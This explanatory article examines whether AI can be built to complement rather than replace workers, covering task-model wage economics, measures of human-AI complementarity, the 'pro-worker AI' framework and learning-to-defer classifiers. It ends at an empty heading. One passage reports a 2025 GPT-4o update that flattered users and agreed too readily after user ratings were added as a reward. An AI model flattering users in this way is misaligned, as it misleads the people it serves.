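# Can AI be trained to complement human workers instead of replacing them?

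## What complementarity means in economics and in machine learning

In economics, a machine complements workers when more of it, or a better version of it, makes an hour of their work more valuable. It substitutes for them when it makes that hour less valuable, usually by doing what they did. Artificial intelligence can do either, sometimes in the same office. Some economists and AI researchers want developers to build complements on purpose, which raises the question of whether complementarity can be expressed as a quantity that developers could use to train a system, test it or manage it as a product.

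In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer does the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent it finding data, converting it and plotting graphs, which a machine could do instead. He distinguished this partnership from the "semi-automatic" systems of the day, in which people mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. He conceded that machines alone may dominate thinking in the distant future, and saw the partnership as an interim whose years "may be 10 or 500". The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) quote Licklider's hope in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* to support their own proposal,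 which sorts technologies into five categories by their effect on workers.

*The Turing Trap*, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), makes a darker version of the argument. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether its answers pass for a human's, and Brynjolfsson thinks that researchers have pursued imitation ever since and that this has hurt workers. If a machine can do what a worker does, the employer can replace the worker. The worker's labor then loses value, the worker loses bargaining power, and the gains go to the machine's owners. The trap is that although a government could still share out the proceeds, people no longer needed for production would be in a weak position to defend their share. A bulldozer, by contrast, makes a worker more valuable, so an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot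 carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

Whether a machine complements or replaces workers depends on which tasks it takes over and what happens to demand for the remaining tasks. Human-likeness is an unreliable way to predict this. The machines that displaced hand spinners and weavers in the Industrial Revolution did not resemble people.

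### Jobs, tasks and wages

The task model, the standard tool in this part of labor economics, treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work that produces output and that a firm can assign to a person or a machine. By Brynjolfsson's count from an occupational database, a radiologist's job has 27 tasks, one of which is reading mammograms. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of making a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts, and transporting and selling the result.

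Automation, in this model, means that a machine takes over a task that people did. It has two opposing effects on the demand for labor. The displacement effect lowers demand directly because people do a smaller share of the work. The productivity effect raises demand because production gets cheaper, so output grows and firms need more of the tasks that people still do. A third effect, the reinstatement effect, occurs when technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines.

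In a simple version of the model from *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)*, lecture slides by the economist David Autor (2026), the wage equals the share of tasks that people do multiplied by output per worker. Suppose people do 60 percent of the tasks and output per worker is $100,000, so the wage is $60,000. Machines then take over another 10 percent of all tasks, and the human share drops to 50 percent.

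- If output per worker rises to $110,000, the wage falls to $55,000.
- If output per worker rises to $130,000, the wage climbs to $65,000.
- The break-even point is $120,000.

Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 50 percent in all of these cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that "so-so" automation, which displaces people but saves little, threatens wages more than brilliant automation does. Their example of so-so automation is poor-quality automated customer service.

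If machines instead improve only at tasks they already do, the human share stays at 60 percent, and a 10 percent rise in output raises the wage by 10 percent, to $66,000. Autor calls this "pure capital-labor complementarity" and gives the example of better robots for welds that robots already made. In this model, AI raises wages when it gets better at tasks it already performs, but may lower them when it takes over tasks that people still do. The effect on wages also depends on the supply of machines. If the supply is fixed, automation bids up the price of machines and workers lose more. Autor notes that if firms can get any number of machines at a constant price, the productivity effect is always large enough to raise wages.

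Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement and reinstatement nearly balanced in the United States between 1947 and 1987, with displacement lowering labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raising it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement lowered labor demand by 0.70 percent a year, while reinstatement raised it by only 0.35 percent. They did not observe tasks directly but inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labor share that input prices could not explain, so the figures are only as reliable as that inference.

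### Three quantities that discussions confuse

When people say that an AI system "complements" its users, they may have any of three things in mind.

Uplift is how much better a person performs with the AI than without it:

score(human + AI) − score(human)

Team complementarity is a stricter condition. The pair must beat whichever of the two is better alone:

score(human + AI) > max[score(human), score(AI)]

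Labor complementarity is the economist's notion. More or better AI raises the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more hour of human work. With Y for output, L for labor and A for AI, the condition is a positive cross-derivative:

∂²Y / ∂L ∂A > 0

Terminology varies between papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call positive uplift "human augmentation" and team complementarity "human-AI synergy". Brynjolfsson reserves "augmentation" for technology that complements labor. Elsewhere the word means only that a person does a task with AI help, regardless of the effect on wages.

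Four sets of accuracy figures show how uplift and team complementarity can differ. The first two rows are invented. The others come from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, which used the same interface and participant pool for both tasks, with AI that was equally accurate on each.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Margin over the better one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
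| Invented, AI at 90% | 80% | 90% | 93% | +13 | +3 |
| Invented, AI at 96% | 80% | 96% | 95% | +15 | −1 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

In the invented rows, uplift grows from 13 to 15 points as the AI improves, but team complementarity disappears, so a developer who measured only uplift would count this as progress.

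*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out when a person and an AI making yes-or-no judgments together do better than either alone. If the pair keeps every answer on which both agree, it beats the AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. It beats the person only if the same holds with the roles reversed. Suppose the person wrongly overrules the AI three times in a hundred cases. If the AI alone gets 90 right and the person catches six of its ten errors, the pair gets 90 + 6 − 3 = 93 right. If the AI alone gets 96 right and the person catches two of its four errors, the pair gets only 95, because the person has fewer errors to catch but still spoils three right answers. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which people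 corrected the AI less where it was much stronger.

Uplift without team complementarity is also the usual experimental result. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Combining the two typically led to losses when the AI was better alone and gains when the human was. A newer analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The pattern held, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better performer. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a test of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain. Most studies in this literature therefore could not have detected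 team complementarity even if it was there.

Complementarity occurs with current methods. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order with advice from an optimization algorithm and a language model. They scored about 10 percent above the better of two pairings, a person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. The 2026 meta-analysis found better team results where the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

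These accuracy scores don't determine what happens to wages. Without AI, a person working through a hundred cases gets 80 right. If the firm can run the 90 percent accurate AI unattended, it gets 90 right answers, and adding the person brings three more. The pair has uplift and team complementarity, but the marginal product of the person's work, counted in right answers, has fallen from 80 to three. If the law requires a person to sign off on every case, no case counts without the person, so their marginal product rises from 80 to 93. Under that rule, even the 96 percent accurate AI, which does worse with the person than without, raises the person's marginal product from 80 to 95. The accuracy scores are the same with or without the rule. The value of the work also depends on how many hours each case takes and how much more customers buy when the price falls.

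Labor complementarity can also exist without uplift. Better welding robots may raise the value of other work in a car factory, including work done by people who never touch a robot.

Economists can state the condition exactly, given enough assumptions. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) does so for an economy in which labor and AI form a composite that works alongside ordinary capital. More AI raises labor's marginal product if and only if

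1/σ > s_K/σ_o

Here σ measures how easily AI substitutes for labor, σ_o measures how easily ordinary capital substitutes for the composite, and s_K is ordinary capital's share of output. If s_K is one third and σ_o is 1, AI complements labor as long as σ is below 3, which allows for substantial substitution. If AI becomes a perfect substitute, σ is infinite, the left side is zero and the condition fails. σ is fixed in the formula, but the worry in the task model is that AI moves into new tasks and so changes how replaceable people are.

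### Objectives, evaluations and metrics

There are three places where a developer could put a target of this kind, and they steer a system by different routes.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them step by step to raise or lower one chosen quantity, the training objective. In reinforcement learning, that quantity is the reward. A scoring rule assigns a number to each output the model produces, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No formula can grade a chat reply, so developers commonly collect human ratings or comparisons of replies, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the reward. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that this setup scores single outputs and involves the person mainly as a source of ratings. They propose a reward for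 the whole interaction, which depends on what both the person and the AI do. They define team complementarity as earning a higher reward by acting together than either party would earn alone.

However, their proposed objective maximizes the joint reward and does not include the inequality. If the AI could earn the highest joint reward by doing everything itself, training would push it to do so. To reward team complementarity directly, a developer would also need to know how well the person and the AI would each have done alone on the same case. That is expensive but possible. Labor complementarity is harder to reward, because no record of a working session contains the marginal product of labor.

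An evaluation, or benchmark, is a test that developers run on a system without changing it. It influences development because people keep the designs that score well and drop the others. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers by convention call a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. They argue that this convention pushes developers toward systems that replace people. This is a position paper and does not measure the effect.

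A product metric comes from actual use, and managers consult it when deciding what to build, release or withdraw. For example, Kulveit and colleagues cite usage reports in which the AI company Anthropic classified 47 percent of tasks as augmenting people in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. This share can change because the model changed or because different customers signed up.

The same data can serve in more than one of these roles, and the results may be bad. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the measures these tests track include time spent and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI also used these ratings as an additional reward in training an update to its GPT-4o model, according to a passage of its account that the blogger Simon Willison highlighted. The updated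 model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI concluded that the added reward and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had held such behavior in check, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Before the release, its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests had seemed to like the model.

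## Pro-worker AI: an economic definition offered as a design goal

Acemoglu and colleagues offer a goal for developers who want to build technology that complements workers. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They admit that this definition sounds innocuous, but argue that many technologies don't meet it.

Expertise here means the know-how required for a particular task, such as welding or translating. It earns a wage premium only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in the United States controllers earn about $145,000 a year, while crossing guards typically earn around $40,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, whereas a controller needs years of classes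 and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

The definition therefore differs from labor complementarity, which concerns the value of an hour of work regardless of who does it. A tool that raises newcomers' pay and lowers veterans' pay might increase the value of the average hour while reducing the value of the veterans' expertise.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues use electricians to illustrate most of their five categories. They expect all five to raise output per hour, so a productivity gain alone doesn't show that a technology is pro-worker.

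| Category | Effect on tasks | Example | Value of expertise | Labor's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Workers get better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Machines get better at tasks they already do | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
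| Automating | Machines take over workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | People get work that did not exist before | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Unambiguously |
| Expertise-leveling | Less expert workers can do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

A better cable stripper can raise or lower electricians' earnings, depending on how far the price of their work falls. Suppose an electrician installs 100 meters of cable an hour at $1 a meter, and a new stripper raises that to 150 meters. If competition then pushes the price down to 80 cents a meter, the electrician earns $120 an hour instead of $100. If the price drops to 60 cents, the electrician earns only $90. This is compatible with the simple task model, where making machines better at existing tasks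 raised the average wage, because the workers who use a machine may lose while labor as a whole gains.

The cable robot does more damage because it makes the electricians' know-how worthless wherever they work next. The damage depends on which task the machine takes over. If anyone could learn to install cable in a few hours, the robot would destroy little expertise. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which took over typing and retyping. But they resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023, because it threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

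Automating the easy part of a job can raise the value of the rest. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations that computers changed over about four decades. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39 percent, but their employment fell by 32 percent because fewer people could do the remaining work. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13 percent and their employment grew by 175 percent. Autor and Thompson call neither outcome inherently good or bad. A developer who aimed only to raise the value of expertise would prefer the first outcome, despite the job losses.

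There is early evidence of the same split with generative AI. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analyzed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that postings fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations where AI could automate many tasks (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). Advertised pay rose where the tasks left after automation required more expertise, but not where they required less, according to the summary in Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026).

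New task creation is the only category that Acemoglu and colleagues consider unambiguously pro-worker. For example, modern buildings need people who can plan and maintain fiber-optic networks, expertise that nobody had before the networks existed. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also distinguish work that requires new expertise from a simple increase in the number of jobs. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Some of the job titles were new, but the skills were common or easy to learn, so the pay was low.

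### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues show how the categories apply to AI by imagining three tools for aircraft mechanics. This federally certified occupation has 161,000 workers in the United States, and its median pay was $79,000 in 2024.

The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through inspections and repairs. Its makers want robots to eventually do the physical work too. Even if those robots are never built and airlines hire more mechanics, pay will fall, because airlines have no reason to pay extra for training that the job no longer requires.

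Some people would still gain from the Automator, such as those who could now leave worse-paid work to become mechanics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite ride-hailing apps as a precedent, because drivers who use them don't need to know a city's streets. By their count, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. (Their main text gives the increase as around 60 percent, but these figures imply 170 percent.) Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. The new drivers came to outnumber the old ones and presumably preferred the work to their alternatives, but Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker.

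The second tool, the AMT Assistant ("AMT" is the paper's abbreviation for the occupation), requires a trained mechanic. The mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes, and the Assistant suggests tests and procedures and fills in the paperwork. It also generates practice cases so that mechanics learn faster. The Assistant is a mixed case. It creates new work, because mechanics can diagnose rare faults that they couldn't before, but it is also expertise-leveling, because junior mechanics can take on repairs that airlines used to reserve for veterans.

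The same piece of advice from the Assistant can create a new task, by helping a veteran with a fault that no one could diagnose before, or give veterans a competitor, by helping a novice with a fault that veterans diagnose every week. A developer therefore could not remove the ambiguity by changing what the Assistant recommends. Which effect is more common depends on who uses the tool and how the airline assigns work.

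AMT Liftoff, the third tool, retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues call it unequivocally pro-worker because there are almost no spacecraft technicians yet whose expertise it could dilute. They concede that this situation is unusual and won't last. In a few years the first trainees will be the incumbents, and they will face competition from people trained even faster by a "Liftoff II". This worries them less, since most people dislike competition and no technology can change that. But the same training tool could then count as new task-creating in one year and expertise-leveling a few years later.

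The wage premium for new work also fades. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) describes a study by Autor and three co-authors of pay in occupations new to the census list. In 2011–2023, people in occupations added between 2000 and 2018 earned nearly 5 percent more than comparable people in old occupations. For occupations added in the 1970s, the premium had vanished. New work that came from technology paid a premium roughly four times as large as other new work did.

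New work also tends to go to younger and more educated people. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that after 1980 much of it appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which were mostly out of reach for workers without degrees who had lost factory and office jobs to automation. So even a technology that benefits some workers and harms none may not help those displaced by other technologies.

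### Applying the definition to real tools

Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for low-wage workers, developed by a start-up with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. Custodians currently use it. A language model reads the work orders and prompts each custodian through the tasks, explaining, for example, how to remove a stubborn grease stain. The assistant then checks the result with computer vision and sends the worker back if something is missing. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the assistant potentially pro-worker, but they do not say this of Flex, the phone app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers.

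They guess that the difference between Companion and Flex is mainly one of "intention rather than technology". Companion's designers want to support workers' autonomy, while Flex is apparently designed for central monitoring and control. They can't predict which design will prevail, or whether employers will find it more profitable to use Companion like Flex.

This is a serious problem for training or testing a model to be pro-worker. If the same prompts and image checks can serve both purposes, no score computed from the model's outputs will distinguish the two. A developer could control some of the things that do distinguish them, such as whether managers see the image checks or whether workers can ignore a prompt without penalty. But those are features of the product and its contract, and the customer may ask to change them.

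The verdict on a search tool for patent examiners is just as conditional. Examiners look for earlier documents that show whether an invention is new. With keyword searches, they might spend a full day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. More Like This, a tool at the US Patent and Trademark Office, takes a document the examiner has found relevant and suggests similar ones, even if they use different words. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features.

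Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call this tool pro-worker. Examiners' judgment becomes more valuable if they use the saved time to make deeper comparisons than they could before. But if they only do the same work faster, the tool may save labor without making their expertise more valuable.

The USPTO has strong reasons to prefer speed. It had nearly 774,000 unexamined applications in 2026, according to FedScoop. *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout*, by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, reports that the office judges its AI projects by measures that include shorter waiting times, better quality, efficiency and higher fee income. Better quality could reflect deeper examination, but none of these measures captures the value of examiners' expertise. The USPTO does say that a related AI tool, Similarity Search, is meant to augment and not replace, but it is referring to its other search tools, not to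 examiners.

Johnson gave a simpler test in an interview with MIT Sloan, saying that technology tends to raise the value of expertise when it lets people do things that no one did before. A developer could try to apply this test by asking whether anyone did the task before the tool existed. But Acemoglu and colleagues say themselves that tasks can be defined broadly or narrowly, and the answer depends on which definition the developer uses. For example, a deeper comparison of patents is a new task only if tasks are defined narrowly; otherwise it is the old task done better.

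Acemoglu and colleagues don't apply the strict test consistently either. One of their examples is a chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform built for couriers with hearing impairments. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, and the chatbot turns the courier's typed text into speech and the customer's speech into text. With it, these couriers' customer reviews went from worse than their colleagues' to better. Acemoglu and colleagues call the chatbot pro-worker because it makes the couriers' other skills more valuable. But hearing couriers were already making these calls, so by the paper's own categories the chatbot looks like expertise-leveling. They often rely on a looser criterion, that a tool should make expertise more useful rather than less necessary.

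### Scarcity and the comparison with education

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition contains a paradox. Expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, as Autor (2024) himself wrote, and a tool that expands people's capabilities tends to make expertise less scarce. Gans suspects most people would count expertise-leveling tools as good for workers. He compares them to his own job, teaching. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling ended their advantage. Gans can't recall anyone objecting that it was bad for workers, yet by the logic of the five categories, its effect on them would be mixed.

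How far a tool helps or hurts the people already in an occupation depends on how many newcomers it lets in and how much demand grows. With a standard demand curve and small changes, the relationship is roughly

% change in hourly wage ≈ (1 − 1/ε) × % change in productivity − (1/ε) × % change in number of workers

Here ε is the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose ε is 2 and a tool makes mechanics 20 percent more productive.

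- If the number of mechanics grows by 10 percent, the wage rises by 5 percent.
- If it grows by 30 percent, the wage falls by 5 percent, though mechanics as a group earn about 25 percent more.

If ε is below 1, wages fall even without newcomers, as they did for the electrician at 60 cents a meter. Workers as a group then also earn less, a possibility Gans raises.

Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a "productivity–scarcity race" and try to estimate which effect is larger. They had language models rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires, with and without an AI assistant, and then estimated how many more people could qualify for each of 923 occupations with AI. In their model, lower entry barriers narrow the pay gaps between occupations, but productivity gains widen them by more. Qualified workers become much less scarce in upper-middle occupations but only slightly less scarce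 in the most expert ones, because few people are close to qualifying for those even with AI. At the bottom, pay rises as workers leave for better jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger admit that the ratings are hard to validate. Their model also holds the set of tasks fixed, so it leaves out the creation of new tasks.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the paradox by separating tasks that are new to everyone from tasks that are new to some workers but already done by more expert ones. When a task is new to everyone, workers' capabilities can grow without diluting anybody's expertise. This distinction works for Liftoff, but it narrows the goal to a kind of tool that they call relatively rare. It doesn't resolve the problem for education, which mostly passes on skills that other people already have. There they would probably accept Gans's conclusion but deny that it is absurd, since they say that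 a technology can fail their definition and still be good for society.

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), a polemic against the paper, ignores this distinction. It argues that the framework effectively rejects four of its five categories of technology, including the one that contains tractors, even though much of the growth in living standards came from doing old tasks with less labor. Acemoglu and colleagues don't reject these technologies; they say that each brings trade-offs for workers. The objection still has some force against a design goal, because a developer who built only unambiguously pro-worker tools would have to rule out the tractor, the oximeter, and probably a good reading tutor.

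Such a developer would also have to know in advance which tools will create new tasks. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) points out that new kinds of jobs often appear only after a technology has spread, as when satellite navigation led to ride-hailing and delivery apps. Gans makes a similar point about an AI teaching aid that Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop. They expect it to give teachers more sophisticated work, but he says it might instead allow more people to teach well, which would make it expertise-leveling.

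### How reliable the AI has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms have reason to keep experts even if AI can already do much of their work, because a tool must be more reliable to automate a task than to help someone do it. Autor and Manyika (2025) also defend this premise in *A Better Way to Think About AI*. A tool that automates a task has to be almost flawless because no one is there to correct it. Nobody would put up with an elevator that regularly got stuck between floors. A collaborative tool can be useful despite its mistakes. Doctors diagnose better with a stethoscope than without one, even though it is far from infallible. If AI is capable but unreliable, it will therefore do more good as a collaborator.

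Autor and Manyika illustrate this with two cockpit systems. In 2009, the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 iced over and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. The pilots, startled and out of practice at flying by hand, stalled an aircraft that could still fly. A head-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight and leaves the flying to the pilot. If it fails during a landing, the pilot is already flying the plane. Airlines have found that there are fewer tail strikes and burst tires when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing systems.

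A fallible tool is useful only if the person checking it can tell when it is wrong. Autor and Manyika describe an experiment with CheXpert, an AI tool that reads X-rays more accurately than two-thirds of the radiologists in the study. On average, giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance. They often overruled it when it was confident and followed it when it was unsure. Autor and Manyika warn that novices often can't tell when a tool is wrong.

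The other half of the premise, that automation must be nearly flawless, is too strong. Autor and Manyika themselves mention self-checkout lines and computerized airline phone agents, which firms use despite their faults. How reliable a tool must be depends on what its errors cost. Suppose a person charges $5 to check each case and catches every error. If an undetected error costs $100, the firm saves money by dropping the person once the AI errs in fewer than 5 percent of cases. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold is 0.05 percent. As AI gets more reliable, firms can first automate tasks where errors are cheap, then tasks where errors cost more.

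Autor and Manyika accept that the boundary between automation and collaboration will keep moving. In August 2025, they expected that AI would probably not be ready to replace experts outright for most of the next decade, but that forecast already looks less certain after AI's progress in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers as unsuited to full automation "at least at present". If the AMT Assistant became so reliable that using its advice no longer required a trained mechanic's judgment, an airline could use it as an Automator, even if its developer never intended to build one.

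## Classifiers trained to cover human errors

Team complementarity is easier to train for than "pro-worker" in the economic sense, because a developer can measure it case by case. Machine-learning researchers first tried this with classifiers, models that sort cases into fixed categories, such as X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia. The classifier decides some cases and passes the rest to a person, and training reduces their combined mistakes.

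Since the 1950s, engineers have studied classifiers that can decline to classify a case. In the standard approach, rejection learning, the classifier incurs a fixed penalty for each case it declines, so it declines when its confidence is too low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the errors made by the person who handles the declined cases, and called this "learning to defer". Its example is a model that detects skin cancer but often misses melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send all suspected cases of these melanomas to a doctor. But if the doctor misses even more of them, the model should classify them itself despite its uncertainty.

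### The loss function

A loss is a number that is higher for worse answers, and training lowers its average over many past cases. In learning to defer, the loss for one case is

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + c)

Here s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. Each time the model defers, c is added to the loss to account for the person's time, so c = 0.05 means the developer would accept one more mistake to save 20 queries. If c is zero, the average loss is the error rate of the model and person together. To train a model on this loss, a developer needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer.

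*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) works out the best policy for when a model should defer to a person. If there is no penalty for asking the person, the model should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. If there is a penalty c, the person's probability of being right must be higher than the model's by at least c.

This loss is hard to minimize directly, because training works by small adjustments and s jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat deferral as one more category. A network that sorts images into ten categories gets an eleventh output, "defer". For each training image, the algorithm raises the score of the correct category, and it also raises the score of "defer" if the person classified that image correctly. They prove that a flexible enough model with enough data learns the best policy.

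They tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of objects, using about fifty answers per image that other researchers had collected from crowdworkers. A simulated annotator who answered like an average crowdworker was right 95.2 percent of the time. The trained system classified 52 percent of the images itself, with 99.2 percent accuracy, and left the rest to the annotator. Together, the system and the annotator were right 96.3 percent of the time. These figures imply that the annotator got about 93 percent of the deferred images right, so those images were harder than average for people too.

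Deferring to a person can help even when the person is less accurate overall than the model. Madras and colleagues had no data on real decision-makers, so they trained a second model with extra information to simulate a person. Using records of criminal defendants, they flipped 30 percent of the simulated person's predictions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The best deferring systems still beat both, because they deferred more often on older defendants, for whom the simulated person was reliable.

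### Training the classifier around the person

A developer could add a deferral rule to a finished classifier. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes this two-stage approach from single-stage training, which trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. Only the single-stage approach changes what the classifier learns.

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the difference with a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. The cases come from two groups, and the person classifies the larger group perfectly. If the classifier is trained alone, its line is a compromise between the groups and probably works for neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the rule can send the larger group to the person, and the line can be fitted to the smaller group. In 200 simulations of a similar problem, training them together raised the combined accuracy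 of the person and classifier by an average of 6.4 percentage points over a method that trained the parts separately.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, get the same effect by letting the model defer partially during training:

loss(correct answer, q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's answer) + c × q

The weight q lies between 0 and 1. When q is close to 1, the model's own answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates the model's limited capacity on cases where q is lower. When the system is in use, a separate rule turns q into a yes-or-no decision on whether to ask the person.

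The researchers tested joint training on two tasks. In the first, volunteers sorted images of galaxies into five classes. One volunteer's label served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than thirty volunteers served as the correct answer. In the second, pathologists under time pressure looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, and a pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct answers.

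Joint training helped small models most. In one family of methods, it reduced the total loss by an average of 39 percent compared with separate training for the simplest galaxy model, but by only 9 percent for larger models. For the lymph-node slides, the average reduction fell from 4.5 percent for the simplest model to almost nothing for larger ones. Wilder and colleagues explain that a small model can't learn the whole task, so which part it learns matters a lot.

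The slides also provide the clearest example of a classifier covering for human errors. A tenth of the slides accounted for more than two-thirds of the pathologists' errors. A separately trained model got 29 percent of these slides wrong, while the jointly trained model got them all right. In exchange, it made more mistakes on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. However, the difficult group contained only about 13 slides, and the total loss fell by just 2 percent.

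Later researchers extended these methods to several experts with different costs and found weaknesses in the early versions. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the 2020 loss lacks a guarantee even for a single expert. Training may fail to find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no mistakes, even when such a pair is available.

All of these early experiments used recorded or simulated answers in place of a person. Nobody worked with the finished systems, so the results don't show how people perform when they receive only the cases that a machine finds hard. They might improve with practice on those cases, or get out of practice on the routine ones, like the pilots of Flight 447.

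### When the model improves

Under this objective, the person stays involved only as long as that lowers the total loss. Suppose queries are free, 80 percent of cases are routine, and 20 percent are unusual.

| | Errors on routine cases | Errors on unusual cases | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| First model alone | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| First model, unusual cases deferred | 5% | 15% | 7% |
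| Improved model alone | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Improved model, unusual cases deferred | 2% | 15% | 4.6% |

With the first model, the person and the model together have an error rate of 7 percent, which is lower than either has alone, so the pair has team complementarity. The improved model is better than the person at both kinds of cases. Deferring the unusual cases to the person would now raise the error rate from 4 to 4.6 percent, so the best policy is to defer nothing, and the person's share of the cases drops from 20 percent to zero. This is progress by the developer's measure, the error rate, which has fallen from 7 to 4 percent.

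If each query to the person carries a penalty c, the model stops consulting the person even sooner. With c at 0.05, it stops deferring unusual cases once its error rate on them falls below 20 percent, even though the person gets only 15 percent of them wrong.

The decline is more gradual if the cases within a group differ. Suppose the improved model's 12 percent error rate on unusual cases is an average of 30 percent on a quarter of them and 6 percent on the rest. If the model can recognize the difficult quarter, and the person gets 15 percent of it wrong, then deferring that quarter to the person lowers the overall error rate from 4 to 3.25 percent. The person still handles cases, but only 5 percent of the total. Deferral should remain useful longest where the person has information that the model never sees, such as a patient's history. Mozannar and Sontag point out that even unlimited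 training data can't replace such information.

When Mozannar and Sontag extended an early loss function by Madras and colleagues to ten categories, the classifier learned never to defer to the simulated expert. Its loss on the training images fell toward zero as it fitted them, while the expert's loss stayed the same. The pair would have done better on new images with some deferral, because the expert recognized some categories perfectly.

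The people who designed the objective would not see this as a flaw. Wilder and colleagues write that the machine would ideally handle every case itself, and that it should consult people because this rarely works in complex domains. A developer who wanted to keep the person involved could reward deferral by making the query cost c negative. In the example, any c below −0.03 would send the unusual cases back to the person. But the pair would then make 4.6 mistakes per hundred cases instead of 4, and someone would have to justify the extra mistakes to the patients or customers they affect.

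### Why people with AI advice fall short

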